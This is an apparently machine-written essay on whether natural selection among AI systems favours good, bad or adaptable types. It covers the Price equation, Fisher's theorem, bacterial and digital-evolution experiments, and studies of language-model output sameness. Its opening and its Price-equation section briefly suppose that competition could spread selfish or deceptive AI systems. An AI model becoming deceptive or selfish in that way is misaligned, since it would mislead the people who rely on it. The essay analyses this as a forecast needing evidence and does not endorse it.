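# Does evolution favour the good, the bad or the adaptable? Evolutionary arguments about the future of AI

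## What natural selection is and what it can favour

Natural selection is a change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Biologists developed the theory to explain plants and animals. Philosophers, biologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have since asked what it implies for a world where many AI systems compete and some spread while others disappear. Several fear that competition will spread selfish or deceptive systems, while others expect it to reward variety and adaptability. A few hold that whatever wins is good because it wins.

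The question is somewhat urgent because AI systems now help design their successors. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) argues that as this practice spreads, the traits of future systems will depend partly on how successfully earlier systems designed and propagated descendants. He expects this process to be very different from biological evolution. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system may design a successor that has little in common with it. People also decide, at least at first, which systems receive computing power.

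Selection among AI systems concerns which of many systems multiply. People also often compare the training of a single model to evolution, but that analogy concerns what the model learns, since in training an optimisation procedure usually adjusts one model repeatedly.

### Variation, heredity and differences in reproduction

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known summary of what natural selection requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

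- Variation: the members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The list includes neither genes nor scarcity. Lewontin stressed that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes, other material in the cell or culture. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster, because that strain's share of the population rises.

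In his simplest case, which involves no organisms, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single molecule of RNA into a mixture of its chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under suitable conditions some of the resulting variants were copied faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture. AI systems can also meet the conditions for natural selection, because a copy of a program resembles the original, developers produce many variants, and users and companies run some variants far more than others.

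Godfrey-Smith (2007) reviews later writers' amendments to Lewontin's list in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Only the trait has to be heritable, not fitness itself. If tall individuals have more children than short ones, and height runs in families, average height will rise in the next generation even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Variation does not have to be random either. Selection can act on variants that somebody designed to be better, though it then explains less of the outcome because the design explains some of it. Godfrey-Smith also considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant for biology, so a breeder's choices count as selection. These points make it easier for AI systems to meet the conditions for natural selection, although a population can fit the Darwinian pattern to a greater or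 lesser degree.

The speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A splits after one day and type B after two. The A population grows by a factor of 2 a day and the B population by a factor of √2, about 1.41. After ten days, one A would have 1,024 descendants and one B would have 32, a difference that counting offspring per individual would miss.

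The conditions also leave open which things reproduce, and several kinds can reproduce at once. Lewontin describes gene variants in house mice that get into more than their share of a male's working sperm. Such a variant does well within the male but badly among mice, because mice with two copies die or are sterile. Where the harm is sterility, a small population dies out if the variant becomes universal in it. Which variant selection favours therefore depends on whether the competitors are chromosomes, mice or populations. With AI, the candidates include individual running copies, model families and the companies that build them.

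### Fitness

Fitness is the expected rate at which a type leaves copies of itself in a given environment. Unlike the everyday word, the technical term doesn't imply health or merit, so a parasite that blinds children may have high fitness.

The word "expected" matters because critics have long objected that Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" is a tautology if "the fittest" just means those who reproduce most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* sets out the usual reply, that fitness is a propensity, like fragility. A fragile glass may never break, and a fit organism may by bad luck leave no offspring. A difference in fitness therefore makes a difference in reproduction likely but doesn't guarantee it. Philosophers still disagree about how to express this propensity in a single formula, because the spread of offspring numbers can matter as well as their average.

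Fitness must also be defined relative to an environment. One of Spiegelman's mutant RNAs resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. A claim that some kind of AI system is "fitter" is likewise incomplete unless it specifies the environment in which the system has to spread, such as the market, the regulator or the network.

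### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let each member of a population have fitness $f$ and a trait $z$, which can be anything measurable: height, speed, honesty, welfare. Let $\bar f$ and $\bar z$ be the population averages, and let $\Delta z$ be the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Then

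$$\bar z_{\text{next}} - \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, z)}{\bar f} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(f\,\Delta z)}{\bar f}$$

where E stands for the average over the parents. The first term is the selection term. It is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when members with more of the trait tend to reproduce more and negative when they tend to reproduce less, divided by mean fitness. The second is the transmission term: the average difference between offspring and parents, with each parent weighted by its fitness.

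The derivation starts with a parent's share of the next generation, which is proportional to its fitness. The new average is therefore $\mathrm{E}[f(z + \Delta z)]/\bar f$. Subtracting the old average $\bar z$ leaves the transmission term plus $(\mathrm{E}[fz] - \bar f \bar z)/\bar f$, whose numerator is the covariance of $f$ and $z$.

Now let $z$ be welfare. Half of a population has fitness 2 and welfare 1, and the other half has fitness 1 and welfare 3. Offspring are exactly like their parents. Mean fitness is 1.5 and mean welfare is 2. After one round of selection, the fitter type makes up two thirds of the population, and mean welfare has fallen to 1.67. If the fitter half instead has welfare 3 and the other half has welfare 1, the same round of selection raises mean welfare to 2.33.

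| | Fitter half has welfare 1, other half 3 | Fitter half has welfare 3, other half 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean welfare before | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of fitness and welfare | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Covariance divided by mean fitness | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Mean welfare after one round | 1.67 | 2.33 |

The fitnesses are the same in both columns, so selection has no built-in moral direction. Its effect on welfare, or on anything else of value, depends on how that thing covaries with reproduction in a given environment. If the first pairing persists, the decline continues, reaching 1.4 after the second round and 1.22 after the third, and approaches 1.

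Two complications matter later. One concerns the moral yardstick. Suppose the population in the first column starts with 100 members and grows freely. Average welfare falls, but total welfare rises from 200 to 250, because there are now 150 members. If limited resources hold the population at 100, total welfare falls to about 167. An ethical view that counts the total and one that counts the average can thus disagree about the same episode of selection, which is why a claim that evolution favours "the good" needs a stated account of what is good. (Whether reproductive success could itself be what makes something good is a separate dispute, which goes back to Spencer and Thomas Huxley.)

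The other complication is that transmission can outweigh selection or cancel it exactly. Suppose that in the first column a designer makes every descendant 0.5 better off than its parent. Selection still subtracts 0.33, but transmission adds 0.5, and mean welfare rises to 2.17. Godfrey-Smith gives an example of exact cancellation, taken from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Twelve people differ in wealth, and the richer ones have more children, but some parents have children poorer than themselves. Selection raises average wealth by 0.11, transmission lowers it by the same amount, and the next generation has the same distribution of wealth as the last. In biology the transmission term often reflects random mutation. Among AI systems it would include every deliberate change that engineers, or the systems themselves, make between versions, and it could be large.

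Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, concedes that the equation predicts nothing by itself, because it follows from definitions alone. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. On his account the equation defines selection, and applying it requires specifying what reproduces, the population it belongs to, the trait in question and the measure of success. That seems right, and it limits every argument about AI evolution. A forecast that competition will make AI systems more deceptive is a forecast of a positive covariance between deceptiveness and success at spreading. Evidence for it has to come from the conditions under which AI systems spread, not from the general theory.

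### Why even fitness need not rise

The trait $z$ can be fitness itself. If there is no mutation and each type keeps the same fitness from one generation to the next, the transmission term is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so the Price equation becomes

$$\bar f_{\text{next}} - \bar f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f} \ge 0$$

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness either rises or stays the same. In the worked example, the variance is 0.25 and mean fitness rises from 1.5 to 1.67. Mean fitness stops rising when the fittest type present at the start has displaced the rest.

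For decades many biologists took Fisher's fundamental theorem to mean that natural selection makes populations steadily fitter. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher meant it to cover only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to natural selection. Fisher attributed the rest to changes in the environment, which for him included climate, rival species, crowding and even shifts in which other genes are common. Price wrote that selection always improves a population's fit to "the conditions that existed an instant earlier". The conditions then change, and Price judged mean fitness about as likely to fall as to rise.

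We should not expect natural selection to produce a lasting rise in a species' average growth rate. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, repeat Fisher's point that a species whose average growth rate stayed above zero would soon overrun the world, and one whose rate stayed below zero would die out. The long-run average therefore has to stay near zero, however strong selection is.

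They illustrate the mechanism with a puzzle about birds. In many species, larger clutches of eggs seem to bring higher fitness, and clutch size is partly heritable, yet clutches do not grow. In the model they discuss, a bird's clutch size depends on how much territory it holds, which depends on how aggressive it is compared with the average bird. Aggressive birds therefore leave more offspring, and aggression spreads. But the total area is fixed, so once every bird is more aggressive, the birds fight harder while the average territory and clutch stay the same size. AI systems or companies that compete for a fixed supply of computing power, customers or attention could likewise get better at competing with each generation without becoming better off.

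Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, gives the sex ratio as another case. When females are in excess, mothers who produce more sons have more grandchildren. As sons become common, each son faces more rivals, and part of the gain disappears. Queller points out that the spread of a trait can also change the environment in a way that makes the trait more valuable and adds to the gain.

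Mutation can keep fitness down even when the environment stands still. Harris reviews a standard model in which fitness has a single bell-shaped peak of height $f_{\max}$ and width $s$, and random mutation scatters offspring over a distance $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The population's long-run growth factor is

$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2 + \nu + \sqrt{\nu^2 + 4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

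With ten dimensions and a peak ten times as wide as the scatter, the population achieves about 61% of the maximum. With a peak only as wide as the scatter, it achieves less than 1%, because nearly all offspring land on the slopes. A population on a low, broad peak can therefore outcompete one on a narrow peak seventy times as high. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments on viruses that support it. A type's success over many generations depends on both how many offspring it has now and what its descendants are like.

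### Three meanings of "favours"

Claims that evolution "favours" something conflate at least three outcomes that each need separate evidence: a type can spread, a population can keep many types, or a lineage can keep its capacity to change.

The worked example describes selection as the spread of a type, which is also its usual meaning in warnings about AI. Selection in this sense tends to destroy variety. By Fisher's theorem, the rise in mean fitness is proportional to the variance in fitness, so selection depends on differences, but in the simple case it also uses them up. After ten rounds of the worked example, more than 99.9% of the population belongs to the fitter type, and further selection has almost no effect unless something supplies new variants.

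Selection can nevertheless maintain many types in a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes two types, each of which spreads when it is the rarer of the two. At equal numbers their advantages cancel, and both persist. Darwin argued that selection keeps two forms of flower in some plant species because the difference promotes crossing between plants. A small change in fitness can decide whether one type takes over or several persist. In the simplest model of a gene with two variants, one variant takes over if individuals with two copies of it are the fittest, and both remain if individuals with one copy of each are the fittest. The claim that "evolution rewards diversity" is therefore true of some environments and false of others. Even where it is true, diversity means only the number of distinct types and how evenly they are represented, so a diverse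 population need not include any type worth having.

It is harder to say whether selection favours adaptability, the capacity of an individual or lineage to do well when its environment changes. One form of adaptability is evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce heritable variants that selection can act on. Either may reduce fitness in a stable environment and bring no benefit until conditions change. Queller compares selection to generals who always fight the last war. A capacity that will mainly be useful later can spread now if it also helps now, or if it has already produced successful variants and is inherited along with them. Otherwise, it becomes more common when the environment changes and lineages without it shrink or die out.

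Which type is more successful can therefore depend on how long one measures success. The encyclopedia's entry on fitness takes an example from Brandon. One type leaves 2 offspring every year. Another leaves 1 in odd years and 3 in even years, also averaging 2. After ten years the steady type has 1,024 descendants and the variable type 243 (the entry gives 512 for the steady type, which is the figure for nine years). Growth multiplies from year to year, so a year below the average lowers the total by a larger factor than a year equally far above it raises it. Somebody who watched only an even year would see the variable type leave 3 offspring to the steady type's 2 and might conclude that selection favours the variable type, which would be correct if every year were an even year.

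## Experiments on variety: bacteria, evolving programs and language models

Whether selection leaves a single type or keeps several depends on whether a type holds its advantage as it becomes common.

### Constant and shifting advantages

If two types start out equally common and have constant fitnesses of 2 and 1, as in the earlier worked example, the fitter type outnumbers the other by 1,024 to 1 after ten generations. A smaller advantage takes longer to have the same effect. With fitnesses of 1.01 and 1, the ratio reaches 1,000 to 1 after about 700 generations. Ecologists have a corresponding rule for species, called competitive exclusion. If two species depend on the same limiting resource in the same way, the one that uses it slightly better eventually displaces the other.

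Fitness can also depend on how common a type is. When a type's fitness falls as it becomes more common, biologists call this negative frequency dependence. Suppose the first of two types makes up a share $p$ of the population and has a fitness of $2 - p$, while the second has a fitness of $1 + p$. When the first type is very rare, its fitness is close to 2 and the second type's is close to 1, so the first type spreads. When the first type is very common, the second has the advantage. The two fitnesses are equal when $2 - p = 1 + p$, which gives $p = 1/2$, and the population moves towards that point from either side. If the first type starts at 10%, it rises to 16%, 23% and 30% over the next three generations and reaches 49% after ten. If it starts at 90%, it falls to 51% after ten generations.

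Swapping the two formulas gives the first type fitness $1 + p$ and the second $2 - p$, so the more common type has the advantage. The fitnesses are still equal when each type makes up half the population, but any departure from an even split grows. If the first type starts at 60% of the population, it reaches 63% a generation later and eventually takes over, while if it starts at 40% it dies out. The starting shares alone decide which type survives, because the two are equally good in every other respect.

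Even where rare types have the advantage, each type spreads or shrinks because of its own fitness, so variety is a by-product of selection rather than something it favours.

### Bacteria in still and shaken vials

In 1998 Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano, then at the University of Oxford, reported an experiment that varied the number of habitats available to bacteria while keeping nearly everything else the same. They started each population from a single cell of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, so any inherited differences had to come from new mutations. They grew some populations in small vials of still broth and others in identical vials that they shook. Still broth contains several habitats because oxygen is plentiful near the surface and scarce below, but shaking mixes them into one.

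Within three days the still vials held many kinds of bacteria, which Rainey and Travisano told apart by the shape of their colonies on a plate. Three types dominated. The ancestral "smooth" type lived in the broth. "Wrinkly spreaders" stuck together in a mat at the surface, where they had oxygen and nutrients. "Fuzzy spreaders" lived mainly at the bottom. The same three types appeared in every still vial, in much the same order, and the variety lasted for the full ten days. The shaken vials showed no such variety.

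Mutations occurred in both kinds of vial, so the difference had to come from what happened to the mutants. Rainey and Travisano let ten populations diversify in still vials for a week and then used each to start two new populations, one still and one shaken. Over the next two weeks the still populations kept their variety, while the shaken ones quickly lost much of theirs. When the researchers returned shaken populations to still conditions, the variety came back.

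They then tested whether rare types had an advantage by adding each type to each of the others at a ratio of about 1 to 100. The rare type gained ground in five of the six pairings. Smooth bacteria and wrinkly spreaders could each invade the other, as in the calculation with $2 - p$ and $1 + p$, and so could smooth bacteria and fuzzy spreaders. But fuzzy spreaders could not invade wrinkly spreaders, and their survival seems to have depended on the presence of the smooth type. Wrinkly spreaders lose their advantage as they multiply because their mat becomes too heavy to float and sinks, which deprives them of the access to oxygen that made them successful.

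The experiment supports "selection favours diversity" for environments with several niches, or ways of living that suit different types. Diversity also depends on trade-offs, because a bacterium that did best at the surface, in the broth and at the bottom would have displaced the others even in a still vial. The order of arrival matters too. In a later experiment with the same species, the smooth population hardly diversified when researchers added a wrinkly spreader before the smooth founders or six hours after them.

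### Variety that grows without selection for it

Variety can also increase when selection doesn't promote it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known argument of this kind in his 1996 book *Full House*. Life began close to the minimum complexity for a living thing, so lineages could become more complex but had little room to become simpler. Even if their changes had no preferred direction, the maximum complexity would still rise over time, because the range could spread only one way. Gould compared this to a drunk who staggers at random between a bar's wall and the gutter, and always ends up in the gutter though he has no tendency to head for it.

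In a small model of this process, many lineages start at zero and move up or down one step at random, except that a lineage at zero stays there whenever it would have moved down. The average position is about 7.5 after 100 steps and about 79 after 10,000, but the most common position is still zero. Gould likewise pointed out that bacteria remain the most common form of life.

One objection is that not all trends are passive in this way. A passive trend should disappear in lineages far from the minimum, since they can move either way. In 1998 the palaeontologist John Alroy compared fossil mammals in North America and found that new species were on average about 9% larger than older species of the same genus, which suggests a push towards larger bodies. Size isn't complexity, so his result doesn't refute Gould, but it shows that whether a trend is due to random spread has to be tested case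 by case. Richard Dawkins objected in a review that Gould had measured progress the wrong way. If progress means the gradual improvement of adaptations such as eyes, arms races between predators and prey can drive it for long periods, whatever happens to complexity.

The palaeontologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that variety tends to grow even without a minimum to spread away from. Their "zero-force evolutionary law", as Matthen states it in a review of their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*, is that in any evolutionary system with variation and heredity, diversity and complexity tend to increase unless something constrains them. By diversity they mean differences among organisms, and by complexity differences among the parts of one organism. They compare the process to the ageing of a picket fence whose pickets start out alike. Over the years one picket loses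 its paint and another cracks, so the fence becomes more varied without anyone intending it.

McShea, Wang and Brandon (2019), in *A quantitative formulation of biology's first law*, point out that diversity and complexity are both measures of variance, which tends to rise as random events accumulate. If each lineage changes by an independent random amount with variance $\sigma^2$ in every generation, the variance among lineages that started out identical is $t\sigma^2$ after $t$ generations. If the typical change is 1 millimetre per generation, lineages will typically be about 10 millimetres from their starting point after 100 generations and 100 millimetres after 10,000. McShea and colleagues use equations of this kind to separate the part of an observed trend that accumulated chance would produce from the part due to selection and constraint.

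Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, propose a rival law, under which diversity and complexity stay the same when there are no evolutionary causes. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. Textbooks usually list mutation and random drift among the causes of evolution, and by that definition an increase in diversity or complexity due to mutation has an evolutionary cause.

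Chance can remove variety as well as add it. In a population of 100 asexual individuals of two equally fit types, with no new mutations, the probability that two randomly chosen members are of different types falls by about 1% per generation, until one type has taken over by luck. The zero-force law is therefore more convincing for separate lineages than for types that compete within one population.

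In *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory*, Brandon and McShea argue that evolutionary theorists have been so preoccupied with selection that they have missed where diversity and complexity come from. Their criticism is reasonable, since a varied population doesn't prove that selection rewarded variety, and in the shaken vials selection removed variety.

### Programs that compete

Researchers have also watched variety appear and disappear among computer programs. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, count Tierra among the first such experiments. The ecologist Thomas Ray built it around 1990. He put a short self-copying program in a shared block of computer memory, allowed occasional copying errors, and had the system delete old or faulty programs when the memory filled up. The programs competed for processor time and memory.

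Parasites soon appeared. Ray's original program was 80 instructions long, while one common parasite had only 45 and lacked the instructions for copying. It reproduced by running the copying code of a neighbouring program. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so parasites multiplied quickly while hosts were plentiful. But they could not reproduce without hosts, so they had an advantage only while they were not too common. Some hosts later evolved resistance, and others exploited the parasites by capturing their processor time. Nobody had designed these roles. Tierra shows that programs sharing an environment can create niches for one another, including niches for parasites.

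*Digital Red Queen* uses a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, to write the variants. The programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which they fight for control of a simulated computer with about 8,000 memory cells. A warrior can crash a rival by writing a halting instruction into its path, and can protect itself by running many copies of its process. At every step the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of fitness. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor receives 1.5 units in total and the loser 0.5.

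In the simplest version, the language model GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly rewrote warriors to defeat one fixed opponent. Kumar and colleagues ran this search against each of 294 warriors written by people. At least one evolved warrior could beat or draw with 96.3% of the human warriors, but a single evolved warrior could do so with only 27.9% of them on average, because each had specialised in the opponent it evolved against.

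In the longer runs, each round added an opponent. The model first looked for a warrior that could beat the starting one, then for one that could beat both of those, and so on. Biologists name such races after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Kumar and colleagues did 96 runs from different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. Winners from later rounds beat or drew with a larger share of them.

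The independent runs converged weakly, and only in behaviour. Winners from different runs became more alike in which human-written warriors they could handle, but their source code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this with eyes, which evolved separately in mammals and insects. The trend appears only in statistics across many runs, and the fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

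The result suggests that similar contests reward similar behaviour. It doesn't mean that one type displaced the rest, because the 96 runs never competed with each other. Within each run, the researchers preserved variety by using a search method called MAP-Elites, which groups warriors by how much memory they use and how many processes they start. A new warrior can replace only one in the same group. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors into a single group, the search produced worse warriors. Variety helped the search, but competition would not have preserved it without the replacement rule.

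Some variety came from cycles like rock-paper-scissors, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These cycles were common when each new warrior had to beat only the latest winner, but their number fell by 77% when new warriors faced the whole history of up to ten opponents. Having to cope with many rivals at once thus favoured generalists and left fewer opportunities for specialists.

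### How alike are language models?

In Daily Maverick's *Smaller brains?*, Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, expects AI to diversify as life has, spreading into all manner of applications much as microbes, plants and animals proliferate in a landscape. He contrasts this with forecasts that pit humanity against a single, unified AI. Some AI systems might be mutualists, which give people something useful and get something in return, while others might be parasites. Brooks suggests that social media platforms began as mutualists and became parasitic when they captured so much attention that users lost sleep and time with other people. He admits this is speculative, and he is mainly interested in how such an environment might affect human evolution.

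Language models offer a partial test, since dozens of companies now build them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used 100 requests that have many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and gave each request to more than 70 models, 50 times per model. They scored the similarity of the answers, with 1 as the maximum, by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For 79% of the pairs of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same family produced the same motto word for word.

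Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are less dramatic than they look. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score much higher even if their ideas differ. Such pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study had no human comparison. About 90% of the answers they re-examined compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity.

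Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured variety by counting identical answers instead of using embeddings. He gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers to that request. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of replies. For 20 categories, he also compared the models' answers with the first examples American students gave when listing the same things. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20.

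| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share naming oak as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Average share of the top answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Average share of the top answer with one vote per model, 14 categories | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers with one vote per model, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The effective number of answers is the number of equally common answers that would give the same spread. The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could while the models gave one word. The students were also a narrow group from around 2004, and Parikh expects a broader population would have been even more varied. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

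Stories show the same pattern. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took writing prompts and human stories from an internet forum and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. Judges read one story and chose which of two others was more similar to it. When the first story came from a model, they chose a story by a different model over one by a person 91% of the time. They judged only 100 comparisons, but automated methods gave similar results on a much larger set.

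Asking models for more variety helps only a little. Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, and 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan. Schaeffer and colleagues found that instructions to avoid clichés spread the embeddings out without significantly increasing the number of distinct ideas. In *IDEAFix* (2026), creative prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas stayed close to one another. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), the most successful attempt to have a model imitate a varied group of people recovered 75.3% of the diversity in the people's metaphors.

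Much of the sameness seems to come from what the models have in common before they compete in any market. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that included one comparing time to a sandwich. The model didn't pick up that comparison, and instead compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. When the added example used a comparison the model already tended to make, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. Five to seven copies of an odd example were enough to teach it, so fine-tuning can introduce new habits, but it mostly strengthens old ones. Parikh found a similar pattern in models whose developers had published versions from intermediate stages of training. The largest shift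 towards the common answers came during fine-tuning, but the versions not yet trained for chat already tended to rank those answers first.

These findings weaken any claim that competition has made language models alike. Developers use similar text and methods, so the sameness may be due more to transmission than to selection, in the terms of the Price equation. It is also unclear whether models are becoming steadily more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found a significant fall in diversity across three years of releases. Parikh found a decline in four of six major model families, but no overall trend once he compared models of similar size. Several recent Claude models had moved away from the common answers.

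Brooks could still be right about applications. A tutoring service, a coding tool and a virtual companion may fill different roles while running on models that all give "oak" as their first answer. But the evidence counts against using the number of products to measure how varied the underlying AI is.

### Which conditions the AI market meets

Like the still vial, the AI market has many niches. Customers want cheap models and powerful ones, search tools and role-playing characters. Parikh's results suggest that some of these niches support unusual models. He scored how unusual each model was in bits, where one extra bit means that its answers are on average half as likely among the other models. Models tuned by hobbyists or for particular personas averaged 2.50 bits, while models from the leading American companies averaged 1.54. Separate national industries have made less difference, since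 models from Chinese companies averaged 1.59.

It is less certain that AI models face trade-offs. Specialist models last only if no general-purpose model can match them at their task for a similar price. If one model can do nearly every job well, the market is more like the shaken vial, however many kinds of customer it has.

Rare systems may have some advantages. A writer might pay for ideas that competitors' tools don't suggest, and an attacker who has learned to fool the most popular model may fail against an obscure one. But much of the benefit of variety goes to society rather than to the buyer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. When many decision-makers adopt the same scoring system, they all make the same mistakes. Even if each has chosen the best system available, society can end up worse off than with less accurate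 but independent judges. An employer who picks the popular hiring tool has little reason to consider that harm. Popularity can also help a system directly, by bringing in revenue and user data for the next version, and the calculation with $1 + p$ and $2 - p$ shows how this advantage can eliminate an equally good rival.

New variants are easy to produce. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that scored 1.61 bits in Parikh's census. Later, after more training on the same base, it released another that scored 3.23, the third most unusual of the 105 models. Its two next-generation models scored 1.89 and 1.81. The census doesn't show why the scores fell. It also can't show whether customers reward unusual answers or avoid them, because Parikh did not weight models by how many people use them.

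## Experiments on adaptability: changing environments and the evolution of evolvability

Selection acts only on differences in reproduction that already exist. If a mutation does nothing today but would be useful in a hundred generations, its carriers leave no more offspring than their neighbours, and it may vanish by chance before it becomes useful. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, ask whether natural selection can produce adaptations for an environment the population has not yet encountered, and write that the conventional answer is no.

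A population can still end up full of adaptable lineages, because changing conditions remove those that cannot cope. Similarly, old buildings in an earthquake zone tend to be sturdy, even if their builders never thought about earthquakes, because the others have fallen down. But the adaptable lineages must already exist when conditions change, so they have to survive the stable period beforehand.

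### Good years and bad years

The simplest way to cope with change is to do tolerably well in all conditions. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. A specialist multiplies by 3 in a good year and by 0.2 in a bad one, while a generalist multiplies by 1.2 or 1.0. On average the specialist multiplies by 1.6 and the generalist by only 1.1. But growth compounds, so long-run success depends on the geometric mean, which for two equally likely outcomes is the square root of their product:

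$$\text{specialist: } \sqrt{3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.77 \qquad \text{generalist: } \sqrt{1.2 \times 1.0} \approx 1.10$$

If each type starts with 1,000 members, ten good and ten bad years in any order leave 6 specialists and about 6,200 generalists.

The specialist's average of 1.6 is correct but misleading. Averaged over all possible twenty-year histories, the specialist grows about 12,000-fold, but more than a quarter of that figure comes from the one history in about a million in which every year is good. The specialist has a 50% chance of being ahead of the generalist after one year and a 13% chance after twenty.

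Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it gives up some average success to make success less variable. A lineage can also hedge by producing several kinds of offspring. Suppose that in a third lineage, every parent of either kind has half specialist and half generalist offspring. This lineage multiplies by 2.1 in good years and 0.6 in bad ones, so its geometric mean is 1.12. It outgrows the pure generalist even though half its members are specialists, which would go extinct on their own. The best mix, with about 29% specialists, grows by a factor of 1.15 a year. In this case, variety within a lineage makes the lineage adaptable, and selection between lineages can preserve that variety.

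In *Diversity versus Structure*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the biologist Alex Stewart compare two ways of dealing with change. Their example of the first is a population of microbes living on a piece of fruit that a warm-blooded animal eats. Most of them die, but a few variants suited to the new temperature survive and breed a new population, and the process repeats when the microbes leave the animal. The second is a more complex individual that detects the change and adjusts its behaviour. Many individuals die at every change in the first case, whereas the second requires extra structure, which has its own drawbacks and may take a long time to evolve.

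Bryson and Stewart conclude that persistence, rather than fecundity, "wins" in evolution. The specialist illustrates their point, since it has more offspring on average but disappears. But persistence isn't sufficient either. A lineage with a geometric mean of exactly 1 could last indefinitely in an empty landscape, but its numbers relative to the generalist's would halve every seven or eight years, and in a crowded landscape it would die out. Long-run growth relative to competitors accounts for both points.

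### Losing early and winning later

Adaptability can determine which lineage wins even when the environment stays the same, because some lineages have more room for improvement than others. The best evidence comes from the biologist Richard Lenski's experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. His laboratory has kept twelve populations in the same conditions for tens of thousands of generations, freezing samples along the way that researchers can revive.

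Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, revived bacteria from generation 500 of one population. They knew which mutations had later taken over, so they could pick two "eventual winners", whose kind would prevail, and two "eventual losers", whose kind would die out. All four were 13% to 23% fitter than the ancestor. Surprisingly, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed constant, the eventual winners would have gone extinct within about 350 generations.

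To test whether the winners had simply been lucky, Woods and colleagues replayed the contest. They started ten new populations from each of the four bacteria and let all forty evolve separately for 883 generations, roughly as long as the two kinds had coexisted the first time. They then took one bacterium from each population and had the winners' descendants compete against the losers'. The winners' descendants were about 2.1% fitter on average, although not every one beat every opponent. A single mutation did not account for the reversal. The first successful mutation raised fitness by 1.8 percentage points more in the winners' populations than in the losers', which would still have left the winners' populations about 4.5% behind.

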